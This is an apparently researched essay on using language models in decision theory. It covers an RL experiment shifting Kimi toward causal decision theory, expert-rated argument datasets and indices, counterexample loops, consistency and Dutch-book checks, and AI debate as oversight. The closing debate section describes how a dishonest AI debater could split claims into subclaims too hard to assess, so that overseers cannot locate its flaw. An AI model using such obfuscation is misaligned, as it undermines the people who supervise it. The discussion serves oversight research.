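*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports an experiment that trained Kimi K2.6 with reinforcement learning. In this method, a model answers a prompt many times, and training makes the higher-graded answers more likely. The researchers wrote 32 prompts, each a prisoner's dilemma between Kimi and another copy of it. In one, each of two boats can limit its catch or strip the lake. In another, each copy writes a haiku, and the payoffs depend on whether the haikus mention a river. The prompts avoided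 words such as "prisoner" and "cooperate," but Kimi reliably recognized the game.

Kimi answered each prompt 16 times per step, and each answer's grade was its average score against the other 15. The basic version has the payoffs of the "hold" or "slash" game, in which a lone defector gets 2 points and the other player loses 1. If 90% of a large group cooperates, a cooperator averages 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8 and a defector averages 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Defectors average more than cooperators in any mixed group, so training favors defection even though everyone scores 0 in a group of only defectors. The researchers stopped after 70 steps, when training had converged.

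The change extended well beyond the games. Over 1,000 samples, Kimi named CDT as the correct theory 3.4 times as often as before. On DTBench, 24 of its attitude answers changed from favoring EDT to favoring CDT and only 2 changed the other way, a net shift of about a third of the answers that had favored EDT alone. Of the 24, only three were about prisoner's dilemmas between copies, while seven involved a predictor and three were abstract. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate with a copy, Kimi answered yes in none of 20 samples before training and in 18 of 20 afterwards.

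Other effects were limited. Kimi never answered that LessWrong recommends irrational behavior in this game, before or after training, because when the question mentioned the forum, its reasoning led it to agree that cooperation is rational. An early run produced scornful remarks about LessWrong users, but the final model was less likely than the original to call them systematically overconfident. Kimi still answered just under 90% of the capability questions correctly, and any decline was hard to distinguish from chance.

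The answers to abstract questions matter here because EDT sometimes recommends defecting against a copy. Suppose Kimi thinks that its copies all cooperate with the same probability, and that this probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Cooperating should then raise its estimate of the chance that the other copy cooperates from 1/2 to 2/3, and defecting should lower it to 1/3. Cooperating is worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 of a point and defecting is worth 1/3 × 2 = 2/3, so EDT recommends defecting. If Kimi defected, that alone would therefore not show that it had moved toward CDT.

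The researchers designed the games to produce the effect easily, and they think companies are very unlikely to train on anything so close to a prisoner's dilemma between copies. But companies do train models to work together, and the direction of any effect depends on how they assign rewards. Rewarding each copy for its own score favors defection, while rewarding all the copies for the team's total favors cooperation and could plausibly move a model toward EDT or FDT in the same indirect way. Engineers choose between these schemes for practical reasons unrelated to which decision theory is correct.

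### Nine verdicts or one?

Agreement is strong evidence when the people who agree could easily have made different mistakes. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) describes how averaging forecasts cancels the forecasters' partly independent errors and keeps what they know. Suppose nine judges each have a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent. If they all agree, the odds that they are right are (0.6/0.4)⁹, or about 38 to 1. If eight of them just repeat the ninth's answer, the odds are only 1.5 to 1.

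Language models are closer to the second case than their number suggests. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. Using models from several companies may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that when models judge other models' answers, their errors are about as correlated across providers as within one.

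The problem also gets worse as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models become more similar as they become more capable, even after adjusting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. This weakens the 2024 finding as evidence for one-boxing, because capable models might converge on EDT either because it is right or because they increasingly share the same biases.

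All these measurements come from tasks with reference answers, and nobody can measure correlated errors on Newcomb's problem without knowing its answer. Still, models often agree with each other on other philosophical questions where philosophers do not. Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* reports that the philosopher David Freeborn found this when he gave the 2020 survey to a range of models. Even when Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, asked seven models to answer as 277 real philosophers, the real philosophers' answers varied 1.4 to 2.4 times as much as the models'.

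The best case for counting the models' agreement as evidence is that they know the arguments on both sides and can apply the theories accurately. Their verdict also goes against most specialists, so they are not just deferring to academic authority. Decision theorists read the same papers and learn from one another, so their opinions are not independent either, yet most people would give them some weight. An opinion can also be worth something when there is no answer key to check it against. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* points out that people know many things they cannot directly verify, such as that the universe did not begin five minutes ago with the appearance of age.

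A defender can also say that the Kimi experiment proves little about the original verdict. Pressuring a mathematician into rejecting a theorem would not cast doubt on the mathematician's earlier reasons for believing it.

This is a fair point, but we have some idea how the mathematician came to believe the theorem, and we can check the proof. We do not know whether the models' original view came from good arguments or from something like the pressure on Kimi. After training, Kimi understood the theories about as well as before but answered many of the disputed questions differently, so its competence did not determine its opinion. In an early run, Kimi dismissed the LessWrong poll as reflecting "shared cultural assumptions rather than independent convergence on the truth," and the same objection applies to a poll of models.

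Agreement among models on one-boxing is evidence for it only to the extent that they would have been less likely to agree if one-boxing were wrong. Suppose there is a 99% chance that nine models would all one-box if one-boxing is right, and a 95% chance that they would all one-box even if it is wrong, because of what they read and how companies trained them. Someone who was 50% confident that one-boxing is right should then become 51% confident after seeing all nine one-box.

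## How well models judge arguments and find counterexamples

A model's opinion about Newcomb's problem is weak evidence, but the model could still help if it can tell good arguments from bad ones. People who disagree about the problem can still agree on the quality of many objections. For example, even a two-boxer can see that "most decision theorists take both boxes" is a poor objection to one-boxing, because it gives a one-boxer no argument to answer. Nozick's story of the two possible fathers is a much better objection to EDT, and Yudkowsky and Soares designed a theory that avoids it but still recommends one-boxing.

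Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues built their dataset of rated arguments on the idea that, if experts agree about how good an objection is, their ratings can serve as an answer key for a model's ratings, even when nobody knows the answer to the disputed question.

### How the experts rated objections

Each item in the dataset pairs a position with a critique meant to refute it. Positions range from a single line to an essay many pages long, and cover subjects such as AI safety, decision theory, ethics and politics. The version described in the team's paper has 442 positions, 951 critiques and 1,458 ratings by six experts. Some critiques were written by people and others by language models. According to *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, the team's announcement of an early release, an expert needed at least several minutes to rate one critique and sometimes more than thirty. Only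 a small minority of the items in that release were about decision theory or AI safety.

The experts gave each critique seven ratings between 0 and 1:

| Dimension | What a rating of 1 means |
|---|---|
| Centrality | The position would collapse if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | The critique completely refutes the claims it attacks |
| Correctness | Everything in the critique is true |
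| Clarity | A reader can work out exactly what the critique is arguing |
| Dead weight | Nothing in the critique contributes to an argument |
| Single issue | The critique makes one point, not several independent ones |
| Overall | The critique refutes the position and is otherwise well made |

To reach an overall rating, raters are meant to multiply a critique's centrality by its strength, then adjust the product for insight, precision and errors. Suppose a position holds that X and Y are independent, that each is 50% likely, and that either would make Z true. Z is then 75% likely. If X is false, the probability of Z falls to 50%, a loss of one third, so a critique that attacks only X has a centrality of 1/3. If the critique makes X half as likely as it seemed, its strength is 1/2. The product is 1/6, which matches the one-sixth fall in the probability of Z, from 75% to 62.5%.

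Under the rubric, an appeal to authority adds nothing to a critique's strength, so "most decision theorists take both boxes" would score zero. A critique that calls a claim unjustified without saying what is wrong with it gets little credit. When a position is ambiguous, raters give extra weight to the plausible reading against which the critique is weakest.

In one item, Claude Opus 4 badly misjudged a critique of an argument that is supposed to get from purely factual premises to a conclusion about what ought to be. Many philosophers hold that no argument can do this. The critique grants that the argument is valid but objects that its first premise already contains an "ought." Claude Opus 4 gave the critique full marks for clarity, found no dead weight, put the product of strength and centrality at 0.9, and called it a "focused, devastating critique." Its overall rating was also 0.9, while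 the experts' overall ratings were between 0 and 0.05.

The word "ought" isn't enough to support an objection of this kind, because a sentence can contain it and still only describe a fact. For example, "Ann believes that people ought to tip" states a fact about Ann. Claude's praise would suit the standard reply to arguments of this type, so Claude may have recognized the reply without checking whether it worked against this argument.

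### How far the experts agree

The ratings are useful as an answer key only if the experts agree. Cooper rated nearly everything, and three colleagues each rated more than a hundred of the same critiques. The team measured the distance between two sets of ratings as a weighted average of the differences, with half the weight on the overall rating. The table shows how far each colleague was from Cooper's first ratings, and how far GPT-5, the best model the team tested in 2025, was on the same critiques.

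| Colleague | Critiques in common | Colleague's distance from Cooper | GPT-5's distance from Cooper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alex Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

So the experts were closer to each other than GPT-5 was to Cooper, though not by a huge margin.

All four also rated a separate set of 52 critiques without seeing each other's ratings, and two more people rated part of it. They then spent seven or eight hours discussing their differences, with instructions not to change a rating merely because others disagreed. Each rater's average distance from the eventual consensus was between 0.08 and 0.13 before the discussion and between 0.06 and 0.07 after it, compared with 0.17 for GPT-5. Most of the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less. The raters came to agree closely on the strength of one critique even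 though they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was true. This is the best evidence for the idea behind the dataset, although it is a single case.

Three disagreements stayed large. One was over a critique of the view that only interference by others can make a person less free, so lacking money does not. According to the critique, it is odd to say that someone whose government removed their legs at birth is unfree to walk but someone born without legs is not. Cooper rated the critique's strength at 0.30, and the other three rated it between 0.70 and 0.83. All four understood the critique in the same way but disagreed about how compelling the comparison was.

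Disagreements like this are a particular problem for decision theory because many of its best-known objections, including the two fathers, the transparent boxes and Parfit's hitchhiker, are stories meant to produce an intuition. The team acknowledges that which stories a person finds compelling is often tied to which conclusion they already accept. It also notes that if a position rests entirely on the claim that one ought to one-box, and a critique rejects that claim, the rater still has to take a side on Newcomb's problem.

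Differences of interpretation caused more trouble than differences of intuition. For example, one position text is a blog post by Oesterheld on whether beliefs about one's own place in the world still matter to someone sympathetic to UDT. The raters could not agree on its main conclusion, even though Oesterheld was on the team, and a critique's centrality depends on that conclusion. Strength ratings between about 0.2 and 0.8 were also imprecise, and raters sometimes found no concrete reason for differences in this range.

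The raters are a small group, and the four who did most of the rating are colleagues at Redwood Research. The team accepts that other raters might have produced different results. A group of causal decision theorists from philosophy departments would be a useful comparison, particularly on the critiques that depend on intuitions.

### Scoring a model's ratings

A model can have good judgment and still be harsher or more generous than the experts. To avoid penalizing this, the team's main measure considers only whether the model puts critiques of the same position in the right order. Take two critiques with human overall ratings h₁ and h₂, where h₁ is higher, and let m₁ and m₂ be the model's ratings. The error for the pair is:

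- h₁ − h₂ if m₁ < m₂, because the model has the order wrong
- (h₁ − h₂)/2 if m₁ = m₂
- 0 if m₁ > m₂

The weighted pairwise ranking error averages the penalties for all pairs of critiques of a position, then averages the results across positions. Ranking two critiques in the wrong order carries almost no penalty if the experts rated them 0.45 and 0.43, but ranking a terrible critique above an excellent one carries a penalty of nearly one point.

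Suppose experts rate three critiques 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and a model rates them 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2. The model correctly rates the third critique below the other two, so the two pairs that include it have no error. It wrongly rates the second above the first, which gives that pair an error of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The average error over the three pairs is 0.4/3, or about 0.13. Random ratings would get each pair wrong half the time, so their expected error is half the average gap between the expert ratings, or about 0.27.

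In the real dataset the gaps are smaller, and random ratings scored 0.173. The paper's results cover 856 pairs of critiques, and most scores have a margin of error of about 0.02.

| Model | Weighted ranking error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| o3-pro | 0.083 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.158 |
| Random ratings | 0.173 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.173 |

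GPT-5's error was a little under half the error expected by chance, while a few models, such as GPT-4.1 nano, did no better than chance. The ranking roughly matches the models' general reputations, which is some evidence that the ratings reflect more than one team's taste. The experts did much better than GPT-5 on the 52 critiques they all discussed. Their first ratings had errors between 0.007 and 0.024 against the final consensus, compared with 0.068 for GPT-5. But with so few critiques, GPT-5's margin of error was as large as the estimate itself, and each expert's own ratings had helped form the consensus.

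Letting a model reason at length before answering made surprisingly little difference. The team compared ten pairs of models, or settings of the same model, with and without "thinking." The thinking version did better in six pairs, worse in three and the same in one, and the scores in a pair never differed by more than 0.015. The team's best guess is that companies trained this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to verify, and that it did not carry over to conceptual questions.

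That may be changing. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a follow-up from August 2026, reports a small test in which extended reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.8's error from 0.065 to 0.050, or by nearly a quarter. The error of Qwen 3.6-27B, a much smaller open model, fell only from 0.108 to 0.100. The test used different critiques from the original paper, so its scores are only roughly comparable with the 2025 ones, but Opus 4.8 appears to be well ahead of every model in the table.

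### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

By August 2026 the dataset had been renamed LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) and had grown to 560 positions, 1,461 arguments against them and 2,140 ratings. Epoch AI describes its new headline measure, the LMCA score, as the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. The model in the worked example has a correlation of about 0.76, so it would score about 76. Even a perfect judge would score below 100, because the experts' ratings contain some noise. The team estimates from how closely the raters agree that the highest realistic score is about 85.

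LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which Cooper and colleagues introduced the same month. DTBench's capability questions make up 20%, as does ACCoRD, which tests whether a model's stated beliefs and preferences are consistent with each other. The maximum realistic score on the index is therefore 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100, or 91. Random guessing scores 0.

Claude Opus 5 had the highest score as of August 10, at 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1, about 17 points below the ceiling. DTBench tests how well models apply decision theories to cases, and Claude Fable 5 got 98% of it right. If Opus 5 did about as well, it lost less than one point there and the other 16 or 17 on judging arguments and on consistency.

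The results did not depend entirely on general ability. Fable 5 beats Anthropic's other models on many tests but scored lower than Opus 5 on this index. Still, scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, with no sign of flattening. The team loosely estimates that the best models will start to reach LMCA's ceiling around summer 2027. If the trend has continued since August, the best score is now above 73.6.

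How well a model judges arguments also seems fairly separate from which theory it favors. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) trained four open models to dislike risking money and other resources. All four then agreed with EDT somewhat less often on DTBench's attitude questions but judged arguments about as well as before. The Kimi experiment had a similar result, with a large change in opinions and little change in competence. A researcher who wants a model to assess objections to CDT may therefore not need one that is neutral about CDT. However, the four models' leanings changed only slightly, and nobody seems to have tested whether a model is harder on objections to the theory it prefers.

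### Good at ranking, too generous in absolute terms

Neither the ranking error nor the LMCA score would change if a model added 0.3 to every rating, because the order of the critiques and the correlation would stay the same. This is reasonable for comparing models, but anyone who uses a model to decide whether an objection succeeds also needs the absolute rating to be right.

In 2025 the absolute ratings were poor. The experts' average overall rating was a little over 0.3, and a program that gave every critique that number would have had a smaller squared error than all but a few of the best models. The follow-up study found a similar weakness in Qwen 3.6-27B. It looked at 100 critiques that the experts had rated at 0.1 or below:

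| Bad critiques by | Number | Qwen's average rating | Share Qwen rated 0.9 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 58 | 0.72 | 29% |
| People | 42 | 0.62 | 10% |

Qwen scored both groups of critiques far too high, especially those written by models. It may have taken fluent, confident writing as a sign of quality. The comparison is not quite fair, because the team had used judge models to choose which model-written critiques to include, and so may have selected ones that such judges overrate. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes this effect as fairly weak. The selection cannot explain why Qwen gave nearly worthless critiques by people an average score of 0.62.

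Stronger models are probably less generous than Qwen, but being too generous matters most when one model assesses another's work. A model's critiques will tend to be fluent and confident whether or not they are good.

### The counterexample game

The index does not yet measure how well models produce objections. Cooper and colleagues' method for measuring this is to ask one model for a new argument against a position in the dataset and have a second model rate it. The second model's ratings are fairly accurate when it is given the rubric and the experts' ratings of the existing arguments as examples. While compiling the dataset, the raters noticed that models' objections typically started with a correct point, apparently by accident, and continued with an example that showed no understanding of it. Raters disagreed about how much credit the correct point deserved.

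*The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) studied a more specific skill that is central to philosophy. A philosopher proposes a definition, someone else describes a case it gets wrong, and the philosopher repairs it. In Plato's *Republic*, for example, Cephalus suggests that justice is paying one's debts, and Socrates asks about a man who lends you a weapon while sane and wants it back after going mad. Philosophy students play this as a game, and Drucker and Mahowald had language models play it with 20 everyday concepts, including "friend," "sandwich," "to lie" and "to forgive."

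Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a simple first definition of each concept. One copy of a model then gave a counterexample to the definition, another copy revised the definition to avoid it, and the process repeated. Each chain ran for 10 rounds when Claude Opus 4.5 took both roles, and for 50 when a mixed group of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash took them. In half of the chains the models saw all the earlier rounds, and in the other half only the current definition. There were 7,200 rounds in total.

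A counterexample to a definition is valid if the definition wrongly includes or excludes the case, and the case is clear and realistic enough to test the definition.

One chain began with the definition "A game is an activity done for fun." The first counterexample was a stressed professional poker player who is not enjoying the game. Five human raters (the two authors and three graduate students in philosophy) and Opus 4.5, acting as a judge, all accepted it, since poker is still a game when a player is miserable. A copy of the model then repaired the definition. The next counterexample was children's make-believe with no fixed rules, which the new definition excluded. Four of the five people thought the definition was right to exclude it because make-believe without rules is not a game. Opus accepted the counterexample, citing developmental psychologists, game theorists and ordinary usage,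 so the loop went on to repair a definition that most of the raters thought was right on this point.

Of 60 counterexamples from the first few rounds of Opus's chains, the human raters judged 32% valid on average and Opus judged 60% valid. In 96 of the 108 cases where Opus and a human rater disagreed, the human rejected the counterexample. Opus tended to quote clauses of the definition and suggest refinements, while the raters gave short verdicts such as "seems totally fine."

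The low acceptance rate does not show that the human raters were right, since they often disagreed with each other. One definition of "accuse" required saying that someone did something wrong. Three of the five raters accepted a mother telling her child, "You left the milk out again," as a counterexample. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.10 and 0.38 for pairs of human raters and 0.42 between Opus and the majority of the raters. Opus judged which counterexamples were better about as well as the people did, but it accepted them much more readily. Qwen was even more lenient when it rated bad critiques.

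### Longer definitions that are no better

The attacks became less successful as the game went on. When Opus played itself, it judged 69% of the first counterexamples valid, but only 17% to 30% of those in the last five rounds. In the mixed group, the rate fell from 48% at the start to 9% in the fiftieth round. Opus judged the counterexamples in both groups, so people would probably have accepted even fewer.

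The definitions had not become so nearly perfect that valid counterexamples would be hard to find. In the mixed group's chains, Opus's ratings of their accuracy rose slightly over the first two rounds and then stayed flat. Their average length grew from 11 words to 95, and their conciseness rating fell from 4.9 out of 5 to 1.7. Many later definitions were lists of special cases. Seeing the earlier rounds also did not help Opus find valid counterexamples. When it could see them, 35% of its counterexamples were valid, compared with 36% when it could not.

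Some definitions also repeatedly gained and lost the same requirement. In the chains for "expert," the requirement that an expert understand principles, not just know a lot, appeared or disappeared about four times per chain. Presumably some counterexamples made it look necessary and others made it look too strict. By contrast, nearly every chain for "forgive" kept the idea of giving up resentment.

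Drucker and Mahowald did not ask people to play the same game, so philosophers working quickly might do no better over 50 rounds. Some of the concepts may also have no good definition. Wittgenstein gave "game" as an example of a word whose instances resemble one another in various ways without sharing any one feature. The models are also old. The mixed group included Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was barely distinguishable from chance on the ranking test, and Opus 4.5 is several releases behind. Later models are better at judging arguments and might well write better counterexamples and repairs.

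### Attacking and repairing a decision theory

A similar loop would be an obvious way to use models in decision theory, but the counterexample study suggests that it would go wrong without supervision. One copy of a model could look for cases where a theory recommends a bad choice, another could revise the theory, and the process could run thousands of times for little money.

Suppose the loop starts with EDT, and the first attack is Nozick's inherited disease case, where EDT seems to recommend baseball over graduate school. An easy repair is to tell the agent to ignore any evidence its choice provides through inherited traits. The next attack might be a prisoner's dilemma between identical twins raised apart, who tend to choose alike because of their genes. The repaired theory recommends defecting, which an evidential theorist will probably dislike, so the next version needs an exception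 to the exception. After 50 rounds, the theory could be a long list of verdicts about particular cases that doesn't explain why any of them is right or how to decide a new one.

The first repair may have been unnecessary, since many defenders of EDT deny that it gives the bad advice in realistic versions of such cases. A judge that accepts objections too easily will treat a disputed counterexample as a refutation.

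In the study, every counterexample, valid or not, led to a repair. Revising the theory only when a judge accepts the objection would be more careful, but it would help only partly, because a human rater would have rejected slightly more than half of the counterexamples that Opus 4.5 accepted. If that rate held for decision theory and each acceptance were independent, a given rater would have only about a 10% chance of agreeing with three accepted objections in a row. Later repairs would build on any earlier mistakes.

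Human theorists have made better repairs. Dai's 2010 correction to UDT, under which the agent chooses one policy for all inputs, dealt with the original version's coordination problem in general, without a list of exceptions. Drucker and Mahowald told the models they tested not to merely list exceptions when repairing a definition, but the definitions became lists anyway.

Decision theory has one advantage over defining "game." A counterexample to a decision theory depends on two claims, that the theory gives a certain verdict in a case and that the verdict is wrong. The best models are now very reliable at checking the first claim, so they could throw out most of the objections that misapply the theory. They could also test each revision of the theory on a fixed set of cases whose verdicts its supporters already agree on, and reject any revision that changes those verdicts. This would prevent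 some of the circling seen with "expert."

Experts themselves disagree about whether a theory's verdict is wrong, and models' generosity toward objections does the most damage on this question. But a model that judges objections too generously can still rank them sensibly. A researcher could have one model write a hundred objections to a theory and another rank them, then read only the top five and reject any that fail before trying to repair the theory.

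## Ways to check a contribution when experts disagree

A researcher who has picked out a model's best objection or most promising new theory still has to decide whether it is any good. If the contribution is a proof, Lean can do much of the checking. For other contributions there are several weaker checks, each of which misses certain kinds of error. Some test the contribution itself, while others test the model and so give only indirect grounds for trusting what it produces.

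### Consistency

If beliefs contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong, and we can detect this without knowing whether any of them is true. ACCoRD, one of the three tests in the Conceptual Reasoning Index, applies this idea to models. For example, Cooper and colleagues ask one copy of a model for the probability of a claim A, and another copy for the probability that A and B are both true. The first probability must be at least as high as the second, because A is true whenever A and B both are. If a model gives a 25% chance that two-boxing is rational in Newcomb's problem, but a 30% chance that two-boxing is rational and CDT is correct, at least one answer is wrong, though the check doesn't show which.

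ACCoRD has 18 types of constraint, some on probabilities and some on preference orderings. Models wrote nearly 14,000 constraints, and the index uses the 567 that the team checked by hand. A score of 100 means perfect consistency. In August 2026 the best models were still well below 100, and the team was very unsure when models would reach it.

Newer models do well on a narrower test. *Latent Coherence* (Potash 2026) tested whether seven models followed the law of total probability, which says that the probability of a claim is its average probability across the possible hypotheses, weighted by how likely each hypothesis is. For example, if a model gives CDT a 20% chance of being correct, and gives one-boxing no chance of being rational if CDT is correct and a 90% chance otherwise, its overall probability that one-boxing is rational should be 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. Potash's questions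 were about evidence such as the track record of a news source. On average, the direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were within two percentage points of the totals implied by their other answers. All seven models were almost perfectly consistent on plain calculations, but questions in decision theory rarely come with numbers, and some models did much worse when the evidence came in words such as "usually" and the claim had several parts.

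Potash's questions had known answers, so inconsistency could be compared with error. In every model, larger inconsistencies went with larger errors, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. This is partly inevitable, because if two routes to the same probability give different values, at least one value is wrong. Researchers can still treat inconsistency as a warning of error on questions whose answers nobody knows.

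Consistency is only weak evidence that a view is right. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly consistent. Committed one-boxers and committed two-boxers could both score 100 on ACCoRD, and a model could improve its score just by becoming more dogmatic. Andrews and Sarkar did find that the more consistent of their 15 models forecast stock returns more accurately, but the differences in accuracy were small. The models' average squared errors all lay between 0.197 and 0.216, even though their measured inconsistency varied by a factor of about 100.

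### Exploitability

Andrews and Sarkar measure inconsistency by how much money a gambler could make from it. One set of forecasts gave a 40% chance that a stock's return would land in one range, a 38.33% chance that it would land in the next, and an 81.67% chance that it would land in either. At those odds, a gambler can buy a $1 bet on each narrow range for a total of 78.33 cents, sell a $1 bet on the combined range for 81.67 cents, and keep 3.34 cents whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that probabilities are inconsistent exactly when someone can make a Dutch book against them.

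Decision theorists use the same method on theories of choice. They look for a series of offers that an agent who follows the theory would accept and lose money on. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes such an offer. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, and the buyer knows all of this.

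Whichever box the buyer takes, there is a 25% chance that the seller failed to predict this and so put money inside. On average, the box is therefore worth 0.25 × $3 = $0.75, and the buyer loses $0.25. EDT and FDT agents decline to buy.

A CDT agent calculates differently because buying a box cannot change what the seller did yesterday. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities, before the agent decides, that the seller predicted no purchase, the first box and the second box. The first box contains money unless the seller predicted that the agent would take it, so it contains money with probability p₀ + p₂. The second contains money with probability p₀ + p₁. These probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. The agent therefore calculates that at least one box has an expected value of $1.50 or more and buys it for $1. After paying, the agent agrees with the seller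 that the box is probably empty.

This case challenges CDT more than Newcomb's problem does. When one-boxers asked why two-boxers weren't rich, Lewis could reply that two-boxers never had a million to choose, but here the buyer could have declined and lost nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that earning less than a rival theory proves little, since any theory earns less in a problem that rewards people for following a different one.

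They also turn the average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. A CDT agent then treats its Tuesday choice as just another event to predict, and expects to buy a box and lose $0.25. It pays the $0.20 to avoid that larger loss, although refusing both offers would have cost nothing.

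Oesterheld and Conitzer go through the replies a causal theorist could make. One is that nobody could predict a CDT agent well enough, but the seller needs only a slight edge over guessing. If she is right 51% of the time, she can put $2.02 in the boxes instead of $3. The agent values one of them at $1.01 or more and buys it, but on average it holds only 0.49 × $2.02, or about $0.99. An agent could try to become unpredictable by tossing a coin. But CDT never strictly prefers tossing a coin, and a seller who can see the toss could empty both boxes in response. A computer program whose code the seller has read may have no way to be unpredictable at all.

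A causal theorist might also say that the case lies outside CDT's scope, just as a car's performance underwater is irrelevant to whether it is a good car. This reply is awkward because the case closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show CDT's merits.

Another option is to defend the Monday payment. Evidential theorists can't easily criticize it, since an EDT agent will pay $10 for a sleep mask to avoid seeing what is in two transparent boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer grant that EDT is inconsistent over time in this way, but they argue that looking at the boxes changes what the EDT agent's choice is evidence of. In their view, nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday, and the CDT agent changes its mind only because it treats its present choice differently from its future ones.

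The remaining replies change the theory. The agent could follow whatever plan it would have committed to before its first decision. That avoids the Monday payment but not the loss in the simple sale, which involves only one decision. It also makes the theory's recommendations depend on whether the agent faced trivial earlier choices. In Newcomb's problem, this version of CDT recommends two-boxing if the agent's first decision is which boxes to take, but one-boxing if the agent had to decide whether to eat a peppermint on the day before the predictor examined the agent.

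A more promising change is to give up precise probabilities. The agent could consider several probability distributions, including one on which the first box is probably empty and one on which the second is, and judge each purchase by the distribution that gives it the lowest expected value. It would then buy nothing but still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

Oesterheld and Conitzer call their case a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT. Even if they are right, the last reply shows that two-boxing could survive. A causal theorist can also accept every figure and still deny that the buyer is irrational. In Newcomb's problem, Schwarz grants that one-boxers usually end up richer but still considers two-boxing rational. A causal theorist could similarly say that the buyer made the best choice given what the buyer believed at the time. Interpretations can also change while the calculation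 stays the same. The post *Dutch-Booking CDT* presents a related betting argument and includes a note that its author's views on how to interpret the argument have since changed.

Language models are well suited to checking whether a proposed theory can be exploited. A model could easily search for offers that an agent following the theory would accept and lose money on, and a person could verify the arithmetic in minutes. The check works only on theories precise enough to determine which offers an agent accepts, and it does not detect theories that lead agents to choose badly without losing money to anyone.

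### Debate

In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one convincingly.

Some evidence suggests that debate helps people answer factual questions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41% to 58%, but it did not improve when a single copy argued for one of the answers. Groups whose votes were weighted did best, rising from 46% to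 65%. Guessing would score 50%, so 58% accuracy would be a weak basis for accepting a philosophical conclusion. Debate helped models less reliably than it helped people. As a judge, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, although that fall could be due to chance.

Other studies of factual questions disagree about how well debate works. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges questioned two GPT-4o debaters about disputed claims, and the results favored debate. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), in which models argued over who committed the crime in detective stories, reached a more pessimistic conclusion.

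Debate is also poorly suited to decision theory. According to Carro and colleagues' review of earlier work, debate helps when the debaters have read a text that the judge cannot see, but without that advantage it does not consistently do better than asking the judge directly. Nobody has hidden evidence in Newcomb's problem, and philosophers have long debated it in front of well-informed judges, who still disagree.

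*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on questions with no known answers. Four models debated 145 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion, and another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates. The debaters won more often when they defended views they already held. When they spoke in turn, the second speaker had an advantage. Yet when a different model compared arguments directly, it rated arguments that went against the debater's own beliefs as better. Because the questions had no known answers, nobody could measure whether the debates brought the judge closer to the truth.

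Models have an advantage when they argue for their own view, and nearly all current models favor one-boxing, so the one-boxing side might win most debates whether or not it is right. A researcher could try to correct for this by giving the two-boxing side to a model that leans toward CDT, such as Kimi after its training on prisoner's dilemmas.

Another problem is that a debater can make an argument whose flaw no one can locate. In the original proposal, a debater can split a claim into smaller ones, and the opponent chooses which of them to attack. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) explains how a dishonest debater can exploit this by splitting an easy question into subclaims that are very hard to assess. The opponent may know that there is an error but be unable to find it. Suppose an argument has 200 independent steps, each 99% likely to be sound. The chance that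 they are all sound is only about 13%, but an opponent who attacks any one step will probably be wrong, and the judge will see the attack fail.

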